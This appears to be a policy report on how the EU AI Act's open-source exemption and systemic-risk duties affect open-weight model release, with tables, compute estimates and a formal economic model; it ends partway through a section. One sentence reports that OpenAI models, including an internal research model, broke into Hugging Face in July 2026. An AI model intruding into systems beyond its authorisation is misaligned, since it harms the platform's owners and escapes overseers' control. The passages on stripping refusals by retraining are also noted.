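# Do legal duties on AI models encourage or discourage open-weight release?

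## Open-weight release and the duties that attach to a model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is essentially a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until the model predicts its training text well. Anyone who has the weights, a description of the architecture (the arrangement of calculations that use the weights) and enough computing hardware can run the model without asking its developer.

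An open-weight model is one whose developer puts the weights, or parameters, online for anyone to download. The term applies whatever the licence allows and whether or not the data and code are also public. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and gives customers access through an app or a programming interface.

The operator of a closed model can see users' requests, ban a customer, patch a fault or switch the model off, but a developer that publishes weights can do none of this to copies on other people's machines. Deleting the original file doesn't remove those copies, and users can retrain them until they no longer refuse harmful requests. This loss of control is also much of the reason people want open weights. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to a vendor, and a company that has built on one need not worry that the vendor will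 withdraw it.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts duties on the developers of AI models, separate from the duties on those who use models or build products around them. The Act waives some of these duties for some freely licensed models, but it adds heavier ones for the most capable models, regardless of licence. Some people think this design rewards developers for publishing weights, while others think it deters them from publishing their strongest weights or from offering them in Europe. Which view is closer to the truth depends a good deal on details of the law that people tend to skip in public debate.

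### Open weights and open source

In software, "open source" means that the human-readable code is public and that anyone may use, change and share it. The nearest equivalent for a model would include the training data and the training code, which few developers release. The AI Act's definition of a free and open-source model is less demanding. The licence must permit access, use, modification and distribution, and the weights, architecture and usage information must be public, but the developer can keep the training data secret.

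Many open-weight models fail the conditions because of their licence. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, which enforces these rules, interprets the conditions. A licence fails if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, forbids redistribution, demands a separate commercial licence for particular uses, or requires extra permission once a product passes some number of monthly users. Charging for the model also disqualifies it. The Commission defines charging broadly, to include making the model free for academic use but paid for commercial use, and offering it only on the developer's own paid or advertising-funded platform. Developers may still sell optional support or premium versions, as long as the model itself stays freely usable.

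The Commission reads the right of use as excluding nearly every restriction except attribution and share-alike terms, but it also allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" if they are proportionate and do not single out categories of users. Developers may also verify who is downloading if they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. A licence with a territorial exclusion, which denies rights to people or companies in named places, would presumably fail these conditions. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

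### The duties, tier by tier

The duties apply to general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Normally, none of the duties apply to a smaller or narrower model.

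Providers, the Act's word for developers who put a model on the EU market, face the following.

| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Ordinary free and open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, on request (Art. 53) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model (Art. 53) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy to comply with EU copyright law (Art. 53) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
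| Public summary of training content (Art. 53) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with the authorities (Art. 53) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for developers based outside it (Art. 54) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notification of the Commission (Art. 52) | No | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing (Art. 55) | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks (Art. 55) | No | No | Yes |
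| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents (Art. 55) | No | No | Yes |
| Adequate cybersecurity (Art. 55) | No | No | Yes |

The heading "ordinary closed model" is slightly misleading, because an open-weight model whose licence fails the test carries the same duties as a closed one.

The open-source exemption therefore removes three duties: two on documentation and one to appoint an EU representative. The duties to have a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary still apply. The European Commission's text of *Recital 104* explains that publishing weights makes a model transparent in some respects, but does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

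The exemption does not cover the top tier. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* reads: "This exception shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks." A closed developer whose next model enters the top tier takes on notification and the four duties of Article 55. An open-source developer in the same position takes on all of those, plus the documentation duties from which it was exempt and, if it has no base in the EU, the duty to appoint a representative. The open developer's duties therefore increase more, though most of the increase is the same for both.

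The duties fall on whoever develops the model and places it on the market. Uploading weights to a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing the model on the market, and so does offering it through a programming interface or a chatbot. A free download also counts if the supply is part of a commercial activity. The developer is still the provider when the repository belongs to someone else.

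People who download and modify a model usually fall outside these rules. The European Commission treats a modifier as a new provider only if the change to the model is significant, and its indicator of significance is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Few modifications today come near that threshold. A modifier who becomes a provider has the ordinary documentation and copyright duties only for the modification, but someone who modifies a systemic-risk model on that scale also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

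### The compute threshold

The Act's long definition of "systemic risk" centers on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure in advance, so the Act uses a compute threshold as a proxy. It presumes that a model belongs in the top tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications).

Developers and outside analysts estimate the figure with a simple formula:

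C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (the word fragments into which developers cut text). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

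Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, operations, which is just under the threshold. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would exceed it.

The Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many recent models instead use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only a fraction of the parameters for each token. Because the formula counts operations, N for these models should be the number of active parameters. For example, training a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, on 15 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than half the threshold. Using the total parameter count would give 9 × 10^25, far above the threshold.

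The legal count also includes more than the formula, which covers only the training passes. The European Commission adds the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples the developer later discards. It excludes the training of a larger "parent" model from which a developer distils a smaller one, so a small model can gain a good deal of capability from a large one without the large model's compute being counted. Developers may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent. For the 100-billion-parameter model above, that margin alone gives a range of 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. Outsiders working from published parameter and token counts can be no more accurate, and are often less accurate, so any claim that a model is just below the threshold needs some caution.

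Crossing the threshold creates a presumption that a developer can contest by showing that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The developer bears the burden of proof, must meet the duties while the Commission decides, and cannot use existing safeguards as an argument against classification. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. Keeping training runs small therefore gives a developer considerable but not complete protection from the top tier.

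The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, through a delegated act. Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models looked set to pass the threshold within months. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a summary for developers, describes the threshold as "currently under review". A developer who planned a training run in 2025 or 2026 could reasonably have bet on the threshold rising before release, which weakens any incentive to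 stay under it.

### Dates, fines and the 2026 amendment

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the enforcement powers began on schedule. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission treats everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run (the initial training on a mass of data) as a single model. If the first version went on sale in July 2025, later versions from the same run therefore appear to share the 2027 deadline. A new pre-training run produces a new model, and the developer's duties for it apply from the day of release.

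*Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, sets the maximum fine for intentional or negligent breaches at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is EUR 15 million for any company with turnover below EUR 500 million, so a start-up with EUR 30 million in revenue could in theory be fined half of that. But fines must be proportionate, and the Commission must take account of commitments under codes of practice. The main one is the Code of Practice of 2025, a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply.

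Besides fines, the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists requests for information, access to a model for evaluation, demands for risk mitigation, and requests that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall can be effective for a closed model, but for open weights it can do little more than stop further downloads from the developer's own page. The Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues", in effect private talks with developers, as its first tool of choice. In late November 2026, it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

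The EU's 2026 revision of the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the rules for models almost unchanged. The delay that many reports described applies to high-risk AI systems (products in fields such as employment or medical devices). The revision entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its full text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not amend the duties and exemption in Articles 53 to 55, the threshold, the fines for model developers or the dates above. The only change to the chapter on general-purpose models is to the provisions on codes of practice. The Commission must now publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate, and the new wording omits its previous option to make a code generally valid across the EU.

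The law's timetable limits what any later evidence can show. A decision that a developer made in 2024 was at most a response to duties that did not yet apply. In the year from August 2025, the duties applied, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. It has been able to do so only since August 2026, a few months ago. Developers plan ahead, and the final text has been public since July 2024, so some may have reacted early, but those reactions are harder to distinguish from the effects of other changes in the industry.

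### Three decisions and two hypotheses

Arguments about regulation and openness often conflate three choices a developer makes: whether to publish a model's weights, where to offer the model in any form, and when. A company that publishes weights worldwide under a licence that excludes Europeans is deciding where to offer the model. A company that holds back a closed chatbot from Europe for six months is deciding when, and no weights are involved. Critics of the Act sometimes cite delays to closed products as evidence that it discourages open release, but such delays cannot be evidence of that on their own.

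Legal duties on AI models could affect open-weight release in two ways. Lighter duties for open models may lead developers to publish weights they would otherwise keep closed, which is called the exemption effect here. The deterrent effect would occur if model-level obligations led developers to withhold, delay or territorially restrict weights they would otherwise publish. These duties may also make no detectable difference, because competition, cost, fear of misuse and other laws already determine whether developers release weights.

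If the exemption encourages developers to publish weights, open releases should increase among models below the compute threshold, under licences that meet the Act's conditions. It gives no reason to expect a change above the threshold, where the exemption is unavailable. Some developers might also stop training runs just below the threshold. Counting developers that already publish weights and only switch from a restrictive licence to a qualifying one would overstate the effect on publication, because they have responded to the exemption without publishing anything they would have kept closed.

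If the duties deter open release, there should be fewer open releases above the threshold than there would otherwise be, perhaps because a developer publishes its smaller models and keeps the largest closed. But a closed systemic-risk model on the EU market carries the same duties. The law would therefore push a developer from open to closed only if the duties are harder to meet once the weights are public, for instance because the developer cannot add a safeguard to a copy that is already on someone else's computer.

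By contrast, a developer can avoid these duties by staying out of Europe. When another company builds a developer's model into a product and sells it in the EU, the European Commission treats the developer as the provider unless it has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it has, the duties pass to the company selling the product. The Commission does not say whether a licence clause is enough when Europeans can still download the files. Even so, if the duties deter release, developers should first exclude Europe in their licences or withhold models there, and only then keep weights closed. The exemption effect should instead favour open release in Europe, since relief from European duties matters only to a developer that wants to be there. If the law has no effect, exclusions should be about as common for models with light duties as for those with heavy ones, and should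 result from other causes such as privacy law.

Legal duties could encourage open-weight release below the threshold and discourage it above. The total number of open-weight releases could then stay flat even if the law substantially changed which models were released openly, and a rise in the total would not rule out deterrence above the threshold.

The exemption effect predicts little about timing. The deterrent effect predicts later releases in Europe than elsewhere, but also a rush to release before 2 August 2025, because models on the market by then gained a two-year grace period. If the law had no influence on timing, releases should be about as common in July 2025 as in any other month.

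## What the legal text rewards and penalises

How strongly the duties encourage or discourage open release depends on how much they cost a developer, and on how much that cost changes when the developer publishes the weights. One way to find out is to compare the costs the Act would impose on the same model as a closed product and as an open release.

### A mid-sized model, closed and then open

Suppose a company in Toronto trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. That takes about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, well below the compute threshold, so the company has only the ordinary duties. It must meet all of them if it sells access in Europe through an API, but if it instead publishes the weights under a qualifying licence, it need not prepare the two sets of documentation or appoint an EU representative.

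The larger set of documentation is a technical file for the authorities. *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (Kazeeva, 2026) lists its contents as the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, the design choices and training methods, where the data came from and how the developer selected it, the computing resources, and the known or estimated energy use. An open developer has to publish some of this anyway. The architecture must be public, and the European Commission expects the public usage information to cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and whatever someone needs to build it into a product. So the exemption mainly spares the developer from explaining how it trained and tested the model, and from recording the compute and energy it used.

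The other set, for companies that build on the model, adds a description of the training data and overlaps even more with what an open developer publishes. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a closed developer must supply this documentation without being asked and keep both sets up to date throughout the model's life.

The EU representative checks that the developer has met its duties, keeps the documentation for ten years and deals with the authorities. It can also resign and report a developer that breaks the rules. An EU developer needs no representative whether its model is open or closed, so it gains nothing from the exemption for open models. Kazeeva concludes that developers outside the EU are the real beneficiaries, and attributes this to lobbying by large American technology companies. The evidence for the lobbying is mostly counts of meetings with officials, which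 show that the companies had access but not that they shaped this clause. But the difference in treatment is clear from the text, so any effect of the exemption should be a little stronger for Canadian, American or Chinese developers than for European ones.

Publishing weights doesn't reduce the remaining duties. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?*, a law firm briefing from August 2025, describes the mandatory template for the training-data summary. The developer must describe its data sources by type and name the most heavily scraped websites, up to the top 10 per cent of the domains it collected from. It must also explain how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and kept out illegal content. These requirements are the same for open and closed models, and the summary is probably the most sensitive disclosure in the ordinary tier for a company worried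 about copyright claims.

A developer with an exempt model must also still cooperate with the authorities, and one that kept no records might have to reconstruct them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

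Few figures exist for what the waived duties cost. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance with the Act can cost up to €400,000 and add as much as 17 per cent to development costs. Those are top-end figures for the Act as a whole, so the waived duties, which cover two sets of documentation and a representative, should cost much less.

The company has to weigh this saving against what a qualifying licence would cost it. It can't charge for the model or reserve commercial use for paying customers. The European Commission also treats collecting personal data in return for a download as payment, unless the data serves only to keep the model secure. And anyone may take the weights, improve them and sell the result under a closed licence. If the Toronto company expected to earn €1 million a year from licensing, it would give up more each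 year than the highest compliance estimate. A company that expected little revenue from the weights, or planned to earn its money from optional support, would make a small saving on a release it would probably have made anyway. On these numbers, the exemption could change the decision only for a developer that already had little preference either way.

### Does the exemption invite evasion?

Some advocates of open source think the exemption does harm. Open Future, a European think tank that works on shared digital resources, argued this in *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), published days after negotiators agreed on the Act. The negotiators had already divided models into tiers, with basic transparency duties for all and heavier duties for the most advanced, and then added an exemption for open models. As a result, an open model can be less transparent and less well documented than a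 proprietary one, and a developer that wants to avoid even the basic duties has a reason to adopt an open licence while ignoring its spirit. Open Future wanted to keep the tiers and drop the exemption for models.

Yew and colleagues include the same worry in a wider catalogue of "avoision", a legal term for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Each tactic they list complies with the letter of the Act, defeats its purpose and saves the company money. They see the exemption as giving developers lighter rules in exchange for contributing something useful to the public. A developer could get the lighter rules while contributing very little, for example by holding back documentation, putting the model behind a sign-up form or a restrictive licence, or publishing a model that hardly anyone can afford to run.

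Kazeeva attributes the problem to drafting. The Act does not define a free and open-source licence. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) can be read as accepting either public weights and technical information or a sufficiently permissive licence, while the articles require both. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI that requires the training code and detailed information about the data, neither of which the Act requires. Kazeeva expects developers to release "openish" models and label them open source.

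The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 have since closed part of this gap. A restrictive licence now disqualifies a model, and so does a sign-up form that collects personal data for marketing. But the guidelines don't disqualify a model that is too expensive for most people to run or whose developer keeps the training code secret.

The waived duties may, however, be too easy to meet to be worth evading, and both critics provide evidence for this. Open Future calls the documentation relatively easy to produce and good practice for any well-run open-source project. Kazeeva finds that a developer would have to disclose nearly everything on the waived list anyway to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. If that is right, a conscientious developer gains almost nothing from the exemption, and it seems unlikely to tempt anyone.

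The two claims can both be true only if developers value the exemption for secrecy rather than for the work it saves. A developer with embarrassing data or sloppy testing might care a lot about not having to document it. But this benefit is limited. Closed developers give the technical file to the authorities on request, and the authorities must protect trade secrets, so the file doesn't reveal their methods to competitors. Open developers also still have to publish the training-data summary.

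The waiver may matter more for the file's entry on training compute, because whether a model falls in the top tier depends on it. The European Commission expects every developer near the threshold to track its compute, but an exempt developer has no standing duty to document it for the authorities. Yew and colleagues describe ways to stay below the threshold, such as distilling a small model from a larger one or spreading training over so many machines that the total is hard to measure. The exemption could make it harder for the authorities to detect these methods.

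Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they have little documentation of companies doing any of this under the AI Act, and rely on precedents from other industries. In 2001, for example, Chrysler designed a car so that American regulators would class it as a light truck, which had looser environmental requirements. The example shows that companies redesign products to change their legal category when it pays. But a carmaker saves money on every vehicle it sells, while an AI developer that publishes its weights saves the cost of some paperwork once per model.

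A company that publishes weights to avoid documentation has still published them, so this kind of evasion would itself be an exemption effect. Open Future is worried about more badly documented open-weight models, not about developers ceasing to release them. If the reply about cost is right, it weakens the hope that the exemption encourages openness as much as it weakens the fear of abuse.

### A model above the threshold, closed and then open

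If the Toronto company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the training takes about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, ten times as many as before. That puts the model in the top tier, where the exemption does not apply.

The first systemic-risk duty, to notify the European Commission, can apply before a developer has decided whether to publish the weights, and it doesn't depend on that decision. The Commission expects a developer to estimate its compute before the main training run starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The notice contains the compute estimate and the method behind it.

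The table shows what changes if it does publish them.

| Duty | If the model stays closed | If the company publishes the weights | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Before or during training | The same | None |
| Documentation, EU representative, copyright policy, training-data summary | All apply | All apply | None |
| Evaluation | Tests include attempts to get around the safeguards | Tests should also cover what users could do by retraining the model | Somewhat higher |
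| Risk mitigation | Filters, monitoring, account bans and fixes remain possible after release | Most safeguards must be in place before release | Higher, sometimes much higher |
| Incident reporting | The company can check its own logs | The company depends on users, researchers and news reports | Higher, or less reliable |
| Cybersecurity | The company guards the weights for as long as it keeps them | The company guards the weights until it publishes them | Lower |

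Much of the cost of the top tier doesn't depend on whether a developer releases the weights. Under the Code of Practice, for instance, developers are expected to assign responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring risk management, and providing assurance that the management works. The people in those roles need staff, money, information and computing resources. The Toronto company would have to pay for this whether or not it published the weights, so the cost can't explain a switch from open to closed, though it could explain a decision to stay out of the EU.

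### Duties that assume control

The case for a deterrent effect therefore rests on the few duties that are harder to meet once the weights are public. De Gregorio (2025) explains in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that the safeguards a company runs on its own servers, such as limits on requests, don't carry over to a downloaded copy. Users can also disable watermarks (hidden signals that identify AI-generated content), and after an attack, investigators may be unable to tell which model the attacker used. De Gregorio concludes that rules written with closed models in mind favour closed models.

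The Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't say that they must be able to patch a model or switch it off. The European Commission's guidelines add that they must do this continuously throughout the model's life, including while it is in use, with effective and proportionate measures. A closed developer can end that life by retiring the model, but a developer that has published its weights can't, because people may keep using copies for years. The guidelines don't say when that developer's duties end.

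The European Commission's one-third rule on modifications suggests that an open developer has to think about what others will do to its model. One reason the Commission gives for the rule is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how so large a change affects systemic risk, which implies that the Commission may well expect the developer to foresee the effects of smaller changes. Stripping out a model's refusals takes far less than a third of the original compute, so it presumably belongs in the original developer's risk assessment. A safeguard that a stranger can remove with so little compute shouldn't count for much in that assessment, though this doesn't make the developer liable for everything a stranger does with the weights.

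The final Code of Practice partly addresses this difficulty. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, says the Code acknowledges that developers struggle to monitor open-weight models after release. The Code encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. Its security commitment also stops applying when a developer makes the weights public, because they no longer need protection from theft. But the Code's examples of safety measures include not offering the weights for download at first, so it treats delaying open release as one legitimate way to reduce risk.

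The open developer effectively has to do before release much of the work that a closed developer can spread over the following years. How much this deters release should depend on what the evaluations find. If the Toronto company's model has few dangerous abilities, the extra work is modest. If the model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, and cheap retraining would remove its refusals, it is hard to see what mitigation would be adequate other than keeping the weights private. For that model, the duties could amount to a ban on open release in Europe, which someone worried about misuse would regard as the law working properly.

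A model's licence doesn't affect whether it enters the top tier, which carries the full systemic-risk duties. De Gregorio therefore overstates the deterrent in one respect, by warning that most open-weight models will lose the exemption and face those duties if regulators read "free and open-source" strictly and require developers to release their training data. If the Toronto company released its 30-billion-parameter model under a non-commercial licence, it would owe only the ordinary duties of a closed model. De Gregorio also worries that a loose reading might let very capable models escape scrutiny, but an open-source licence wouldn't keep them out of the top tier. De Gregorio was writing about a draft of the Code, and the Commission's later guidelines don't require training data.

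A developer whose model is above the threshold may also be able to regain the exemption. If it persuades the European Commission that the model is not among the most advanced, the model leaves the top tier, and a qualifying licence should then bring the usual waivers. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a moving standard and considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. This should especially help open developers, because their models have tended to trail the best closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the lag was between 5 and 22 months, depending on the task, although the gap has since narrowed. However, the Commission can later reverse its decision if the facts change.

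### Leaving Europe out

The deterrent matters only if the model is on the EU market. Offering its weights for download in the EU on a public hub normally puts it there, but the guidelines leave the details to case-by-case assessment under the EU's general product rules. Clifford Chance finds that important questions remain open. The largest is how to treat licences that exclude certain territories, as some from Meta and Tencent do.

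Suppose the Toronto company publishes its larger model with a clause that forbids use in the EU. A software firm in Texas downloads it, builds it into an accounting program and sells the program in Germany. Under the European Commission's rule on exclusions, the Texas firm takes over the duties if the clause also covers products meant for the European market.

The guidelines are less helpful when a start-up in Berlin downloads the weights directly. They treat a developer that makes a model available to a company on the EU market as the provider, and that passage mentions no exception based on the licence. The Toronto company could argue that it did not meet the Act's test of supplying the model "for distribution or use on the Union market". Its argument would be stronger if it also blocked downloads from European internet addresses. Until the Court of Justice rules, a developer that relies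 on a licence clause alone is taking a legal risk.

The Texas firm would have to summarise training data it has never seen and carry out the systemic-risk duties for a model it didn't train. The European Commission gives relief to companies that modify a model, but none of it applies to this firm. The firm would also be breaking the licence. So although the law passes the duties downstream, few companies are likely to accept them knowingly, and in practice an exclusion keeps the model out of European products.

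For the developer, the downside of excluding Europe depends on the model's tier. A clause that discriminates by territory probably disqualifies a mid-sized model from the exemption. If the exclusion failed in court, the company would owe all the documentation that an open licence would have spared it. If the exclusion held, the company would avoid only the duties that still apply to exempt models, which are to have a copyright policy, publish a training-data summary and cooperate with the authorities. Above the threshold, the company has no exemption to lose and many duties to avoid. If developers respond to the Act's incentives, they would exclude Europe mainly for their largest models.

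Keeping a model in-house may not take it outside the Act either. The European Commission treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the platform where many developers publish their weights. OpenAI reported that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role. After that report, Andrš (2026) warned companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that models they never release are outside the Act.

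If the Toronto company keeps its large model private and publishes smaller models distilled from it, it might still owe the systemic-risk duties for the large model. That depends on whether distillation counts as essential to the smaller products, which is an open question. If it does, withholding the weights would make the duties easier to meet but would not remove them, so the company would gain less from secrecy than the deterrence argument implies.

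### State laws without an exemption

California and New York regulate the most powerful models without any exception for open release, so their laws can't produce an exemption effect. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, so it covers published weights. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. Both laws should deter open release less than the EU's systemic-risk duties do, because a developer can write a report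 about an open model as easily as about a closed one. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, might have deterred open release more. De Gregorio objected that the bill's duty of "reasonable care" would fall hardest on developers that can't see or control how others use their weights.

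## What formal economic models predict

The duties that the exemption waives seem to cost little compared with what a developer can earn from a closed model. Economic theory can put a figure on how much a duty would have to cost to change a release decision, and can describe what developers would do if there were no duties. Economists work this out using games, simplified settings in which each firm chooses its most profitable action while anticipating how the others will respond. A game can't show that a law has had an effect, but anyone looking for an effect in release data needs to know which patterns would appear without the law.

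### A game with an openness rule

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, built the game-theoretic model that most closely resembles the AI Act's open-source exemption. A regulator announces how open a model must be to count as open source, and a developer whose model falls short bears an extra cost. The developer of a general-purpose model responds to this rule, as does a specialist firm that fine-tunes the model for a particular field and earns money from the result.

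The firms first bargain over how to split the revenue. The developer then decides how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ω | Openness, from 0 to 1. At 0 the developer releases nothing, just above 0 the model is closed, and at 1 everything is public with no limits on use |
| θ | The regulator's openness threshold, also from 0 to 1 |
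| p | The cost to the developer of falling short of θ |
| α₀ | The model's performance before the specialist works on it |
| α₁ | Its performance afterwards |
| δ | The developer's share of revenue under the bargain, from 0 to 1 |
| ε | What the developer gains in reputation from openness, per unit of final performance |
| c | The cost of running the model, per unit of final performance |

Revenue equals final performance, so α₁ is also the amount of money the two firms have to share. The developer's payoff is

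U(developer) = [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

where p applies only if ω is below θ. The specialist's payoff is

U(specialist) = [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

As the developer opens the model (raises ω), it gives up its share of sales and gains reputation. It also pays α₀ω to document and release the model and manage the safety risks of release, but it saves on servers because users of an open model run it themselves. The specialist's costs rise disproportionately with the size of the improvement it makes. These costs are also divided by ω, so any improvement is nearly impossible when the model is almost closed.

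Given these costs, the specialist does best by raising performance to

α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2

When δ is 0.5, c is 0.01 and the model is half open, performance improves by about 0.19 whatever its starting level. That nearly triples performance for a model that starts at 0.1, but adds less than 4 per cent for one that starts at 5. Opening a weak model therefore brings in much more outside help, relative to its starting performance, than opening a strong one.

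### How much a duty would have to cost

Suppose the developer is choosing between a closed model and one that just meets the threshold. The closed model earns it (δ − c)α₁ − p. The open one earns [εθ + δ(1 − θ)]α₁ − α₀θ − cα₁(1 − θ). Setting the two equal and solving for p gives Proposition 3 of the paper:

p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

The developer releases the model's weights only if p exceeds this amount. The terms in the bracket are the developer's costs from openness (lost revenue and release expenses) minus its benefits (reputation and lower running costs).

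With δ = 0.5, ε = 0.15, c = 0.01, θ = 0.5 and α₁ equal to α₀, the bracket comes to 1.34, so the required p is 0.67 for a model with performance 1 and 3.35 for one with performance 5. Setting α₁ equal to α₀ is a simplification that ignores the specialist's work. Proposition 3 makes another by using the same α₁ for the open and closed models, although the specialist can improve only the open one. Letting α₁ respond lowers the two figures to 0.61 and 3.29.

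These are large costs. At performance 1, the two firms' combined revenue is 1, so the duty would have to cost about two-thirds of what the model earns. If that revenue were €1 million, the duty would have to cost about €670,000, well above the top estimate of €400,000 for complying with the whole AI Act.

Much of this figure, however, comes from Qiu and colleagues' assumption that the cost of opening a model is proportional to its performance. At θ = 0.5, that cost alone accounts for 0.5 of the 0.67. Uploading weights and writing a model card costs far less than half of what a successful model earns, though the same may not be true of serious safety work. If opening were free, the required p would fall to 0.17 at performance 1 and 0.85 at performance 5. The lower value corresponds to a duty of €170,000 on a €1 million model, which is at least conceivable.

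The required cost rises with performance in either case, because the developer of a stronger model has more revenue to lose. The paperwork that the Act waives costs roughly the same for a weak model as for a strong one. If the exemption changes any release decisions, it should mostly do so for models that would earn little as closed products.

In the worked example, the developer can also refuse to release the model. Before any penalty, it earns 0.49 from a closed model at performance 1 and loses 0.18 from a half-open one. It would therefore withdraw the model once the penalty p passed 0.49, before p reached the 0.67 at which opening would beat staying closed. Opening is profitable only if the developer's bargained share δ is above 0.86. In the paper, the firms renegotiate, and δ can rise towards 1 when the rule pushes the developer to open up. The specialist can accept this because δ applies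 only to the closed part of the revenue. With a half-open model, the specialist still keeps half the revenue when δ is 1.

### Who gains and who loses

A rule of this kind can make both firms better off when the model is weak. In an example from Qiu and colleagues (α₀ = 0.1, c = 0.05, ε = 0.1), the developer keeps the model closed without regulation, and each firm earns about 0.048. With a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05, the developer opens the model just enough to comply, and the specialist raises its performance from 0.10 to 0.27. The developer then earns 0.058 and the specialist 0.109.

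The firms don't agree to this by themselves because they settle the split before the developer chooses how open to be. In the regulated outcome, the developer's share δ is 0.97. If the specialist agreed to that share without a penalty in place, the developer could keep the model closed and earn about 0.092. The penalty cuts that to 0.042, which is less than the developer earns by opening the model, so the specialist can trust it to do so. But the penalty of 0.05 is about half of everything the closed model earns, and a light duty wouldn't have this effect.

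For a model with performance 1, the rule can at best transfer money between the firms, which each earn about 0.49 without regulation. If the penalty is high enough to make the developer comply, raising the threshold makes the model more open, increases the specialist's earnings and reduces the developer's. The specialist also improves the model more, so users may benefit.

If the penalty is too low relative to the threshold, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty. The penalty then doesn't make the model more open, and it leaves the specialist worse off because the bargain shifts towards the developer. If both the penalty and the threshold are very high, the developer withdraws and neither firm earns anything.

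Qiu and colleagues suggest scaling penalties to a model's performance, so that developers of strong models don't treat them as just a business expense. The AI Act instead denies the exemption to the top tier. By the logic of the game, this prevents few open releases, because most of the developers who lose the exemption would not have released their weights for a modest saving.

### Strong models stay closed without any law

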